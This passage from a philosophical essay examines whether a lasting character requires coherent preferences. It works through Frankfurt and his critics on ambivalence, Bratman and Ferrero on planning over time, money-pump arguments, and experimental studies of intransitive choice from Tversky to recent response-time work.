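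Velleman argues that the Rat Man became ill because he acknowledged only his love and repressed his hatred, not because he was ambivalent. As Peeters explains it, repression kept the two emotions from mixing, so they went on pulling him violently in opposite directions. Frankfurt tells ambivalent people to separate themselves from one of their competing desires, so Velleman concludes that the Rat Man was suffering from something like Frankfurt's cure. He adds that identifying with some of our motives involves imagining that we are those motives, which he calls a "common defensive fantasy". On this view, if Ruth separated herself from her desire to go, she would be pretending to be someone who had never had it.

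Lippitt's *Forgiveness and the Rat Man* connects Velleman's argument to forgiveness, and argues that an important kind of forgiveness, whether of oneself or others, inherently involves ambivalence. Ruth might forgive herself for being abroad when her son broke his leg and still hold it against herself.

Frankfurt replied that repressing a desire means hiding it in the unconscious, and that identification neither requires nor allows this. The woman who stopped drinking, for example, knows about her craving and talks about it, but gives it no weight. In *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, Davenport (2015) defends wholeheartedness by arguing that Lippitt does not target the best available version of Frankfurt's position. But Davenport agrees that Frankfurt is unclear about how repression and wholeheartedness differ.

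Frankfurt's reply seems right but incomplete. Ruth could say openly that she still longs to go and has decided not to let the longing run her life. Velleman's case shows that an attempt at wholeheartedness can turn into repression, not that it must. The case also involves only one patient, and we know him through the interpretation of Freud, whose theories remain controversial. But if Freud described him correctly, his love and his hatred both lasted for years, so deep division did not prevent lasting patterns of feeling.

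### Living with values that conflict

Repression and wholeheartedness are not Ruth's only options. Gunnarsson describes five ways of responding to ambivalence, which in her case would look like this:

- **Rejection:** she gives up field work for good, and it no longer counts for her.
- **Transformation:** she finds a compromise, such as training field surgeons from home, and embraces it without regret.
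- **Residual ambivalence:** she does one of these things, but feels the loss of what she gave up.
- **Division:** she pursues both lives separately and stops asking which is better.
- **Radical ambivalence:** she pursues both lives and keeps asking which is better, without ever reaching an answer.

Marino (2011) defends ambivalence against Frankfurt and Korsgaard in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self*. Gunnarsson reads her, along with Velleman and several others, as defending only residual ambivalence. On that reading, someone can keep valuing things she can't have together, provided she reaches a verdict about what to do.

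A defender of unity can accept this. Ruth's verdict gives her actions a single author, as Korsgaard requires, and her regret may simply reflect what she gave up. Whether Frankfurt can accept it depends on how strictly we read him. If being resolutely on one side means that the rejected option no longer counts at all, as Gunnarsson reads him, a surgeon who misses the field hospital is not wholehearted. If it only means that she isn't restless or trying to change, she may be.

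Radical ambivalence is harder for a defender to accept, and Gunnarsson argues that it is sometimes the only way of being true to oneself. He builds his case on the film *Donnie Brasco*, in which an FBI agent infiltrates the Mafia and comes to value the life he is pretending to lead. Gunnarsson imagines the agent continuing with both lives and never settling which is right for him. This conflict is worse than Ruth's, because she would happily do both if she could be in two places, whereas a criminal undermines the values an agent fights for. Even so, Gunnarsson thinks the man's actions need not defeat one another, since he could be a policeman in Berlin on workdays and a criminal in New York at weekends.

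A follower of Korsgaard would ask who is leading these two lives. Carol Rovane, whom Gunnarsson discusses, suggests that for much of the film Brasco is two agents, each with a coherent point of view. That describes division well enough, but in radical ambivalence someone still compares the two lives and fails to choose, and it is natural to think this is one person. Gunnarsson leaves open whether such a person is autonomous, rational or living well. He claims only that the person may be true to himself, which is the part of the dispute most relevant to endorsed character.

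### Wanting two things because both are good

Feldman and Hazlett go further and argue that being torn can be the right response to the world. They define ambivalence as wanting something and wanting its opposite, without judging that either would be better. They first argue that it can be fitting to have both desires, because it is fitting to desire what is good, and it is often good in some respects that something happens and good in other respects that it does not. If Ruth only wanted to go, she would be missing what is good about staying, and vice versa. Belief is different, because it is never correct to believe both a statement and its denial, which can't both be true.

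This alone does not justify being ambivalent. It is fitting to want an éclair because it is delicious and not to want it because it is poisoned, but nobody should be undecided about eating it. Feldman and Hazlett therefore describe four situations in which it is reasonable to reach no verdict. The options may seem equally good. There may seem to be no fact about which is better, because the values involved can't be compared. The matter may be too complicated to expect anyone to work it out. Or the choice may change what the person values, leaving her no stable standard to judge it by. Their main example is someone deciding whether to have a child, which could involve any of the four. Ruth's decision is complicated too, since she can't know how many patients would die without her or what her absence would do to her children.

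A defender of unity might answer that seeing the good in something does not require wanting it. Ruth can agree that making violins is a fine way to spend a life without wanting to make them, and nobody could want everything that is good. She could likewise stop wanting to do field work while still seeing its value. Frankfurt also concedes that being drawn in several directions is sometimes the only reasonable response, and denies only that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake. These claims are compatible because a fitting response, such as grief, can still be bad to have.

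In a further argument that bears directly on character, Feldman and Hazlett imagine someone who is torn about having a child because she is committed both to personal autonomy and to continuing the family line. Both values make her distinctively who she is, so siding unequivocally with one would betray the other. If Ruth stopped caring about her vocation tomorrow, people who had known her for twelve years would say that she had changed. A defender may think the change is for the better, but Ruth could not change in this way unless she already had a character while she was torn.

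### Whether being torn damages agency

According to Coates, the Unificationists make three charges against ambivalence. They say that it prevents people from resolving their wills, which autonomy requires; that it prevents them from fully affirming their choices, which deprives their lives of meaning; and that it makes them act in self-defeating ways, so that they lack integrity. Coates answers that ambivalent people can still resolve their wills and affirm their choices in the ways that matter, and that they need not act in self-defeating ways. Ruth can resolve to go because the hospital needs her, and stand by that decision, while still feeling the force of her reasons to stay.

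Coates also argues that autonomy, meaning and integrity all depend on "normative competence", roughly the ability to recognise reasons and respond to them. When there are strong reasons on both sides, this ability often makes people ambivalent, and wholeheartedness can then be a defect. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon must choose between killing his daughter Iphigenia and failing his army. Swindell presents him as identifying with both desires and unable to rank them. Frankfurt says he has to betray himself, because both loves are part of what defines him. For Coates, the horror is that Agamemnon ends up embracing the killing wholeheartedly.

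Defenders of unity could say that Agamemnon's fault is moral, and that a will can work perfectly while serving a terrible end. Frankfurt's view allows this, since he describes the unity of a free will as "purely structural". Coates would say that a will is not working properly if it no longer responds to the reasons against killing one's child. The two sides disagree about what a will is for, and further study of Agamemnon's case is unlikely to resolve that.

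Whether torn people defeat their own aims is partly a factual question. Ruth might accept every posting and cancel a week before the flight, which would let down the hospital and spoil the spring at home. Coates shows that a torn person need not behave like this, but we would have to observe torn people to find out how often they do.

### Conflict as a lasting trait

After twelve years, Ruth's sister can predict that Ruth will phone home every night if she goes and be short-tempered until June if she stays. These are lasting patterns of feeling and response, so being torn is part of Ruth's dispositional character. Rodogno argues in *Attachments and the moral psychology of internal conflicts* that we can understand such conflicts only by reference to a person's attachments. Ruth's conflict has lasted because both of her attachments have, and it would have ended if either had faded.

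Other long conflicts are less settled. Feldman and Hazlett's draft describes Sergio, who enjoys going out with David but is put off by David's impatience with ideas. Saying that "part of him" loves David could mean that Sergio loves some things about David and not others, or that he loves him at some times and not at others.

A third surgeon might decide every January that only medicine matters and every September that only his family does, each time sincerely repudiating his previous view. This alternation is regular enough to be a dispositional trait. But he has no endorsed character on this matter, even though he is wholehearted all year, because none of his commitments lasts that long. Ruth is never wholehearted about it, yet she has stood behind the same two commitments for twelve years. Being undivided at each moment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting endorsed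 character.

Ruth might even endorse the conflict. She may prefer to remain torn because she thinks that if she could leave home without a pang, she would love her children too little, and that if she could stay without one, she would have stopped caring about her patients. Frankfurt seems to rule this out. *A Note on Wholeheartedness* (2010) quotes his claim that it is a necessary truth about us "that we wholeheartedly desire to be wholehearted", and remarks that it is then odd that some people seem ambivalent when urged to be wholehearted. A defender could say that Ruth is wholehearted about being torn. This would preserve the claim that a settled character requires unity, but only by counting a woman who has never decided how to live as unified.

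She still has to answer the charity every January. She could adopt the kind of policy Bratman describes and go in alternate years, without concluding that one commitment matters more than the other.

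## Keeping a course over time without a complete ranking

If Ruth decides to work abroad in alternate years, the decision helps only if she still abides by it next January. By then she may have the same evidence and the same two commitments, and see no reason to go abroad just because the year is even. Transitivity and completeness don't settle whether she would be making a mistake if she ignored her decision, because they concern her preferences at a single moment. On one view, every requirement of rationality concerns only a single moment.

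### Rationality one moment at a time

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends this view for beliefs. He imagines Fickle Frank, a physicist who holds four different theories of quantum mechanics between breakfast and afternoon tea without learning anything new, and a conference in Frankfurt where different physicists hold these theories. Frank seems irrational but the conference does not, which suggests that people must fit their beliefs to their own earlier ones in a way that they needn't fit them to other people's. Hedden rejects this contrast, arguing that the physicists may disagree because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does all day, they would have to agree too.

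His view combines two principles. According to Synchronicity, the attitudes you ought to have at one time do not directly depend on your attitudes at other times. The past can still matter indirectly, through the memories and evidence it leaves you with now. According to Impartiality, your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

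Hedden argues for both from puzzle cases about identity. In one, a woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York, which vaporises her body and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as Lefty, as Righty, as both or as neither. Hedden thinks that if Lefty learns something new, we can work out what she should believe from her evidence alone, without first settling whether she is the same person as Pre.

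This conflicts with conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs. Under that rule, your confidence in a hypothesis H after learning E should equal your earlier confidence in H given E. If Lefty is Pre, the rule ties her to Pre's earlier confidence. If she is a new person, she has no earlier confidence, so the rule lets her start from any reasonable opinion. Hedden concludes that the requirements of rationality should not refer to identity over time.

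His paper covers only belief, and preferences may not work the same way. If they do, coherence does not require an agent that lasts over time, and Agent 1 breaks no rule by drawing a new ranking every morning. Hedden expects a rational person's beliefs to stay consistent over time anyway, because their evidence changes little from one day to the next and so supports much the same beliefs. Preferences lack this source of consistency unless reasons limit what anyone may prefer, as Broome thinks they do. A traveller with all the evidence about Cardiff and Bangkok may still be free to prefer either.

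In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) grants Synchronicity but denies that it rules out requirements over time. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves because at any instant it occupies only its own space. Motion happens over an interval, and so does disobeying a policeman who shouts "Don't move!" Similarly, even if the present moment fixes what someone should believe now, we can still ask whether she reasoned well in reaching her current beliefs.

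Podgorski holds that the norms that apply over time govern processes such as reasoning, in which earlier mental states cause later ones. If a series of lightning strikes to the head happened to give someone the opinions that good reasoning would have produced, she still would not have reasoned. This also suggests an answer to the teletransporter case. If Pre got halfway through a calculation and Lefty finished it, we could check the whole calculation for errors without deciding whether they were the same person.

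So rational requirements can span time, but a requirement to change one's mind well still permits changing it. Ruth could accept the posting in January and cancel it in February, reasoning impeccably both times. Something else has to explain why she should keep to her plan.

### Plans, policies and Sartre's young man

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, looks for the explanation in plans. Most of what people do belongs to a larger plan that they have only partly filled in. Someone who plans to spend Friday in Leeds still has to work out how to get there, but she can ignore invitations to lunch in London that day. A policy is a plan for every occasion of a certain kind, and some policies concern which reasons to count. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, gives the example of a recruitment committee that decides to give great weight to an applicant's field,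 to use affirmative action to break ties, and to ignore rank. The woman who gives her craving for a drink no weight has adopted a policy of this kind about one of her desires.

These plans and policies make up much of what Bratman calls a person's standpoint. To govern herself at a given time, she must choose in line with her standpoint, and it must be coherent enough to be "a clear place where the agent stands". This kind of coherence doesn't require a complete ranking, as his main example shows.

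In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man in wartime France must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He thinks that neither value outweighs the other and that they are not equal. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Both decisions express something he values, so Bratman counts him as governing himself each time. But "shuffling" from one decision to the other breaks the continuity between them, so he governs himself less well over time. If he had kept to his first decision, his incomplete ranking would not have stopped him from governing himself over time.

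Bratman accepts that it can be reasonable to change plans. A law student who learns something new may sensibly switch from criminal law to tort law, and her plan to earn a degree still connects what she does before and after the switch. The young man has learned nothing new, and he could have kept his old plan without acting against anything he values.

It is harder to say why the thread should matter to him. Bratman first suggests that intentions exist to settle questions in advance, but he finds this inconclusive, since they might exist to settle them only as long as the reasons strongly favour the plan. He then compares one person acting over time with several people acting together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly through the other's intentions, and they fit their detailed plans to each other's. Similarly, a woman who decides in the morning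 how to handle an evening interview relies on herself to fill in the details later, and in the evening she fills them in to fit her earlier decision. The influence runs only forwards in time, as it does between generations of cathedral builders.

This explains why many people value staying on course. It might not persuade someone who didn't care about acting "together" with her earlier self, and Bratman's model includes this concern as an end that people who govern themselves over time normally have.

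Ruth's choice shows in more detail how a policy can work around a gap in someone's preferences. Let G be going abroad and S staying at home, and suppose she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. To check that this is a gap and not a tie, we can improve one option slightly. Suppose the charity offers to fly her home for a weekend halfway through, and call this G+. She prefers G+ to G. If she were indifferent between G and S, she would have to prefer G+ to S, but she is as torn between G+ and S as she was between G and S.

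She now adopts a policy of going in even years and staying home in odd ones. In an odd year the charity offers G+, and she stays home. The next year it can only afford G, and she goes. She has not decided that staying is better than G+, or that G is better than staying, so her ranking is still incomplete. Yet her hospital and her children know years ahead where she will be each spring.

She has only one preference among these three options, for G+ over G, and she makes the other choices by following a policy. Someone who took each choice to reveal a preference would wrongly conclude that her preferences form a cycle, since she took S over G+ and G over S, and would always take G+ over G.

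A defender of coherence might say that Ruth's policy has completed her ranking, because she now prefers going to staying in even years. That is a fair description if preferences are dispositions to choose. But then the ranking is complete because she made a lasting commitment, so she cannot have needed a complete ranking to make that commitment.

### Taking up an earlier standpoint

Ruth's policy will fail if she disregards it next year. Her continued existence won't prevent this, as Ferrero (2022) explains in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*. A pigeon can peck at seeds for an hour and be better fed afterwards, without any idea of foraging for an hour. The pigeon and its activity both persist, but at each moment the pigeon is concerned only with the seeds in front of it.

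Many human activities need more than this. In *What good is a diachronic will?* (2008), Ferrero contrasts activities that merely add up with those that have a structure. A pigeon that stops eating early has just eaten fewer seeds, but a builder who stops before placing the keystone of an arch may be left with a heap of stones. To build the arch, he has to choose each step with the whole arch in mind and expect to keep thinking it worth building.

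People can decide and act only in the present. Ferrero uses "temporal self" for the person as she is while she can directly decide and act. Today's Ruth can make a policy for next January, but next January's Ruth will ultimately decide whether to accept it. A person may come to feel that an earlier standpoint is no longer hers simply because time has passed.

Ferrero thinks Ruth can't overcome this by reminding herself that she made the policy, because the reminder is ambiguous. If it means that she is continuous with the woman who made the policy, it is true but doesn't help, because someone can remain continuous with her earlier self even if what she cares about changes enormously. If it means that she is still committed to holding her life together as that woman was, it would support the policy, but it is true only if she takes up the earlier standpoint now, so she can't use it as a reason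 for doing so.

Ferrero concludes that fully extended agency requires identification across time, in which a person's earlier and later selves share one standpoint that is not tied to any particular moment. He likens an earlier decision to an invitation that the later self usually accepts without noticing. Without identification, Ruth might still go abroad because she had signed a contract with a penalty clause, but she would then be manipulating her later self. She might also go because her later self happened to want the same thing for its own reasons, in which case the two would be co-operating as colleagues might.

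Ferrero agrees with Galen Strawson that people can choose to live an "episodic" life instead, as a succession of selves that do not identify with one another. Such a person might be cheerful and impatient for eighty years, so she could have a dispositional character. An endorsed character seems to require identification, because a commitment that each new self felt free to disown would hardly last. But the shared standpoint need not rank everything. Ferrero describes it as partly stable and partly open-ended, and requires only that the person try to live up to some standard of unity over time, whether or not she succeeds.

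### Lives lived in stages

Millgram thinks accounts like Bratman's describe only parts of a life. Other species specialise by evolving long necks or sharp beaks, whereas people specialise by learning, and can do so several times. Each speciality has its own methods and standards of success. An academic philosopher learns which journals matter and how departments rank, and adopts policies that suit that profession. He may later become a journalist, and then a media consultant.

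Policies work well while the surroundings are stable. Millgram's main example of policies failing is a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany, whose policies are to heed his old supervisor, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of his career decisions. He loses his post and has to wear a yellow star. His supervisor tells him that times are bound to improve, and the reports of what is happening to others like him sound like outlandish rumours. Staying would be consistent with all his policies, but he has to drop them and flee to save his life.

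If self-government consisted in acting on such policies, the professor's escape would not be self-governed, though he is clearly thinking for himself. Millgram argues that he could not have prepared a better policy, such as one for emergencies, because nobody can prepare a policy for what nobody can foresee. Policies specify what to do under certain conditions, and the professor's old policies did not cover the conditions he now faces. No one could write a single policy for every situation either, because each speciality has a vocabulary that outsiders don't understand.

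Millgram therefore describes human agency as segmented. Each stage of a life has roughly one "spine" of policies, and no further policy connects it to the next stage. The change need not be dramatic. Children, for example, rework their goals and self-image as they move from school to school and then to a job. Between stages, people have to rely on signals such as boredom, frustration and interest to recognize that their old standards no longer work. Millgram admits that he can't yet fully explain how this happens.

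Bratman could accept much of this, because he presents his model as one form of self-government and allows that a new project sometimes completely replaces an old one. Millgram constructed the professor's case to make his point, so it is little help in judging how often people discard everything at once. The professor's policies are mostly about whom to believe and how to run a career. If he flees for his children's sake, and would have done anything for them ten years earlier, the most important part of his endorsed character has lasted.

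But suppose that some people do change as thoroughly as Millgram thinks. Their wants could be coherent at every stage, and their commitments would still last only as long as a career. Those commitments would end because people had responded sensibly to changed circumstances, not because their wants were incoherent.

### Surviving a change of character

Millgram thinks a person can survive such a change, and he compares people to butterflies. A butterfly has little in common psychologically with the caterpillar it was, but it is the same animal, because metamorphosis is part of how butterflies live. In his view, a person can likewise replace her goals and standards wholesale and forget most of her past, and her former self would still have had reason to care about her future, provided she managed the transition in the right way.

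Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking when it is rational to change one's preferences. Sometimes you can best satisfy a desire by giving it up. Suppose you have no marbles and want as many of your neighbour's as possible. He is tired of guarding them, so he offers you five if you come to want exactly five. If you keep your present desire, you get none. Macintosh proposes that a set of preferences is rational only if having a different set would not be more likely to bring about what the first set aims at. He thinks people can change their preferences in such cases, if not directly, then by taking a pill, undergoing hypnosis or choosing their company carefully.

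An obvious objection is that if people are their preferences, the marbles will go to somebody else. Macintosh answers with an extreme example in which Christ wants as little harm as possible, and an enemy will attack his people unless Christ would retaliate. Someone who only wanted to minimise harm would not retaliate after an attack, because retaliating would add to the harm. So Christ has reason to acquire the preferences of Dr. Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. In another version, someone wipes Christ's brain against his will and conditions him to have the same new preferences.

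Macintosh holds that Christ survives in the first version but not in the second. In the first, he changes by reasoning from what he values, as persons do, much as they change their beliefs when they get new evidence. In the second, his old values play no part in producing the new ones. Podgorski makes much the same distinction between changes caused by reasoning and changes caused by lightning.

So a person can survive the loss of his character even if his survival depends on his psychology. The new man has neither Christ's gentleness nor his commitment to avoiding harm, even if that commitment explains why he changed. Yet his preferences could be coherent both before and after the change. If Macintosh is right, rationality can even require someone to give up a character to serve the values it embodied.

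Combining preferences from different times can also create incoherence where there was none. Macintosh imagines wanting to spend all his money on films now and foreseeing that at fifty he will wish he had bought a house. If he had to treat both preferences as current, he would have to prefer films to a house and a house to films. He concludes that a rational person only has to satisfy her present preferences, though these may include a wish to satisfy later ones. Someone who identifies with her future self, in Ferrero's sense, presumably has that wish and must then decide how much weight to give it.

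### Buying back the same box

So far, coherence has not ensured that a character lasts. The causal claim is that a character can't last without coherence. The money pump seems to support this claim by showing how much cyclic preferences can cost an agent. The woman with the Christmas ornaments, for example, prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. Suppose she owns box 1 and would pay more than £1 each time to swap her box for one she prefers.

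A trader offers her box 3 for box 1 and £1, and she accepts. She then accepts box 2 for box 3 and £1, and box 1 for box 2 and £1. After three trades she has her original box back and is £3 poorer. If she began with £30 and kept trading this way, she would have no money left after ten rounds, even though she preferred what she got in each trade to what she gave up.

This threatens her savings more directly than her character. After losing the £30, she still has the same taste in ornaments. The trader depends on this, because if her taste changed he couldn't predict which box she would pay for next. The causal claim also requires that losses like these gradually damage a person's character, perhaps because poverty makes a generous woman grasping. That may happen to some people, but we can't infer it from the arithmetic.

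Coherence at each moment would not protect her either. Agent 1, whose ranking changes daily, might start with A and pay to swap it for C on Monday, then for B on Tuesday and for A again on Wednesday. It would also end up where it started and 3 poorer, though its preferences were not cyclic on any day. To be safe from the trader, an agent needs some connection between what it wants now and what it will do later.

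Foresight is one such connection. As Ferrero explains, decision theorists call an agent "sophisticated" if she starts only plans that she expects to stick to, given her later preferences. Suppose the woman knows that there will be at most three offers and that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can reason backwards from the third offer. If she holds box 2 then, she will buy box 1. Accepting the second offer therefore means finishing with box 1 and £3 poorer, while refusing it means keeping box 3 and being only £1 poorer. She prefers box 3 to box 1, so she will refuse. This makes it safe to accept the first offer, and she pays £1 for a box she likes better than the one she had.

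A more patient trader can still exploit her. Suppose he will visit three times whatever she says, and each time will offer the box she prefers to the one she then holds:

- **Third visit:** she will buy, whichever box she holds.
- **Second visit:** if she buys, she will finish two boxes further along the cycle, and if she refuses, only one. She prefers the box that is two along to the box that is one along, so she will buy.
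- **First visit:** if she refuses, she will buy box 3 and then box 2, and finish with box 2. If she accepts, she will make three purchases and finish with box 1. She prefers box 1 to box 2 by more than the extra £1, so she accepts.

She loses £3 and has her original box back, having foreseen every step.

She can defeat both traders by deciding to make one swap and then keeping to her decision. Edward McClennen calls this "resolute choice". Ferrero illustrates it with a dieter who could go to the trouble of hiding fattening food from herself but instead leaves it alone because she has decided to. But on his second visit the trader will offer the woman a box she prefers, and she will have to turn it down.

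Bratman discusses the same difficulty in cases of temptation. Suppose you resolve in the morning to have only one glass of wine at a party, knowing that once there you will think more would be better. He doubts that the resolution alone can outweigh your judgment at the party. But if you also care about governing your own life over time, you have a reason to keep the resolution that you can recognise even then.

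Bratman does not want this reason to support every resolution. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, you win a large prize for intending to drink a toxin that will make you ill, and you receive the prize before the time comes to drink. Bratman suggests considering whether you would later regret keeping the resolution. You would regret having drunk the toxin for nothing, but not having stopped at one glass. The woman with the ornaments would presumably be glad to have kept her £2, so her resolution passes this test.

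If she keeps to her policy, she has both cyclic preferences and a lasting commitment. This counts against the causal claim, because the policy has given her the protection that coherence was supposed to provide.

She could also refuse to trade at all, or stop once she recognised box 1. Preferring one box to another doesn't oblige her to pay to swap them. She might still act on her preferences whenever someone let her choose one of two boxes for free, which would answer the objection that a preference she never acts on is not a preference.

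### Why gaps are harder to exploit

Incomplete preferences can also lead to a loss. Suppose Ruth, before she adopts her policy, has accepted the posting with the weekend at home, G+. A colleague who wants the posting asks her to stay at home instead. She doesn't prefer either option, so she may agree. The charity then asks her to fill a vacancy on the original terms, G, and she may agree again. If she agrees both times, she has given up her weekend at home for nothing.

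But Ruth has no preference for making either swap, so someone who tried to exploit her would have to hope that she went along with it. The woman with the ornaments, by contrast, wanted each new box more than the one she held and would pay to get it.

Ruth can also protect herself by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up. After giving up G+, she may stay at home, but she may not then switch to G. The same rule would protect the woman with the ornaments, since she could not accept box 2 after giving up box 1, but she would have to turn down a box she prefers to the one she has. Because Ruth's preferences are transitive, following the rule from the start can never require her to refuse something she prefers to what she has.

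Without some such rule, an agent can lose as much money through a gap in its preferences as through a cycle. Ruth is so torn between going and staying that a £1 fee wouldn't settle it. If she agreed to every swap she had no preference against, someone could charge her £1 each time she changed her mind. To follow the rule, she has to remember what she has given up and take it into account when she chooses. That means giving her own past choices a weight she wouldn't give a colleague's, which would conflict with Hedden's Impartiality if that principle applied to choices as well as beliefs.

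## How consistent people's choices are and how stable their personalities

The woman with the Christmas ornaments is imaginary, but psychologists have looked for real people who choose as she does. The best-known attempt is in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He designed a set of options to lead people into cycles, because he wanted to see whether he could produce them reliably, not whether people's preferences are transitive in general.

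### Tversky's gambles

Each of his five gambles paid a prize with some probability and otherwise paid nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore that difference when they compared neighbouring gambles and to take the bigger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, and so on. Between a and e the difference in probability is obvious, so the same people would choose e over a, completing a cycle. An employer's preferences could form the same kind of cycle if he hired the more intelligent of two candidates whenever their test scores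 differed by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky picked the eight who showed signs of this pattern and tested them once a week for five weeks, until each had chosen between every pair of gambles twenty times. The majority choices of six of them formed cycles, and five of the six showed a pattern too strong to attribute to chance by his statistical test. The first student took a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but took a over e only 15 per cent of the time.

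The students didn't realize their choices were intransitive. One of them described his rule to Tversky almost exactly as above and, when asked, said he didn't think it could lead to intransitive choices. In a second experiment, with pairs of college applicants instead of gambles, a student who saw the record of his own cycles said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky explained the rule to him, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

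These results don't show how common cycles are, because Tversky selected his subjects and tuned his gambles. Of another 36 students, 13 met his criterion for a likely cycle on the original gambles, but only 6 did on a set with wider gaps in probability. The results do suggest that a tendency to choose in cycles can last for weeks. Students selected in the preliminary session went on to choose in cycles over the following weeks, and the two sessions of the applicant experiment were about two weeks apart. These students are the closest real example so far of Agent 2, which gives the same cyclic answers every day.

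### Cycles or changes of mind

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that Tversky's students may have been more like Agent 1, which is coherent every day but keeps changing its ranking. In their example, a graduate student called Jim meets his adviser three times a week and offers her two places to choose from each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is transitive on every occasion. The cycle that makes Jim wonder whether she is irrational appears only when he adds up her choices.

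So a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't prove that her preferences were ever cyclic. Regenwetter and colleagues use a different test. Write P(A,B) for how often someone chooses A over B. If she has some transitive ranking each time she chooses, however often it changes, then for any three options

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose she puts A above B 90 per cent of the time and B above C 90 per cent of the time. Each comparison fails 10 per cent of the time, so both hold at least 80 per cent of the time, and whenever both hold she must, by transitivity, put A above C. If she chose A over C only 70 per cent of the time, she would exceed the limit of 1, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Jim's adviser stays within it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

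For Tversky's first student, the figures for gambles a, c and e are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.15, which give 1.15. That is over the limit, but with only twenty choices per pair it could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed all eight students and found that six exceeded a limit somewhere, but only one by more than chance would plausibly explain. They then ran their own version with eighteen unscreened students, who each made 818 choices. One student exceeded the limits significantly with both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals.

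This is a good defence of transitivity, but it gives up stability. The model lets a person have a different ranking every time she chooses, and the more her choices vary, the more her ranking has to change to explain them. If Regenwetter and colleagues are right, the students' choices were coherent because we no longer expect a person's ranking to stay the same from one day to the next. The students' wants might still have been steady in another way. Jim's adviser, for example, ranks the meeting places differently on Mondays and Fridays, but she wants a short walk on both days.

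Passing the test doesn't prove transitivity either, as Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that switched at random between the two possible cycles over three options would never have transitive preferences, but it would choose each option half the time in every pair. The sum would be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, well within the limit.

Psychologists still disagree about whether Tversky's pattern replicates. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent attempts did not reproduce it, whereas Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find many people whose majority choices form predictable cycles. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because some of the dispute is about whether such cycles, which Jim's adviser also shows, should count.

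Suppose lottery A pays £2, £4 or £9, B pays £1, £6 or £8, and C pays £3, £5 or £7, each with equal chances. If we draw from two of them independently, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with a probability of 5/9. Someone who always took the lottery more likely to pay more would choose in a cycle, although all three pay £5 on average. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries inspired by this paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they had considered transitive explanations.

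### Timing the choices

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to try to settle whether cycles in people's choices are mostly mistakes. People usually take longer to choose when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when they are most likely to make mistakes. If mistakes caused most cycles, most cycles should contain at least one slow choice.

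In the first of two existing data sets on choices between lotteries, participants had cyclic majority choices in about 20 of 95 possible cases on average. In just over half of those cycles, every choice was fast by that person's standards. In the second data set, the average was 47 of 306, and every choice was fast in 90 per cent of the cycles.

This count alone wouldn't rule out changing preferences, because Jim's adviser might make up her mind instantly every day. So Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also apply a stricter test to each pair. They set a time limit, count only the choices made within it, and check which option leads. If the same option leads (or ties) whatever the limit, and leads outright for at least one, they conclude that the person really prefers it. One participant passed this test on every link of a cycle, choosing:

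- a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425;
- a 38 per cent chance of $425 over a 35 per cent chance of $450;
- a 35 per cent chance of $450 over a 41 per cent chance of $400.

This reverses Tversky's pattern. The participant twice gave up a little money for a slightly better chance, then undid both trades in a single choice. Another participant had a similar cycle, but Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did not count it as genuine because one link failed the test.

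They call their evidence conclusive. It is strong if equally strong preferences always produce equally fast choices. Their model assumes this, but the assumption could fail if, for example, some lotteries are quicker to read than others. Still, the evidence makes it hard to believe that every human cycle is an accident. In both sets of data, participants also avoided roughly four-fifths or more of the possible cycles, so the people who cycled were far from chaotic.

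### Scoring consistency

Counting cycles doesn't distinguish small inconsistencies from large ones, so economists often use an index that measures how costly the inconsistency is. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) scored members of a large Dutch household panel on how well some utility function could explain their choices. Each person completed 25 rounds, dividing tokens between a blue and a red account at exchange rates that varied by round.

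Suppose that in one round a woman can have up to 100 blue tokens, up to 50 red ones, or any mixture at that rate, so each red token means giving up two blue. She takes 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits are reversed, and she takes 40 blue and 20 red. In the first round, 40 blue and 20 red would have used only 80 per cent of her budget, so she seems to prefer 20 blue and 40 red. But in the second round that preferred mixture would also have used only 80 per cent of her budget, and she turned it down. No utility function that rises with each extra token fits both choices.

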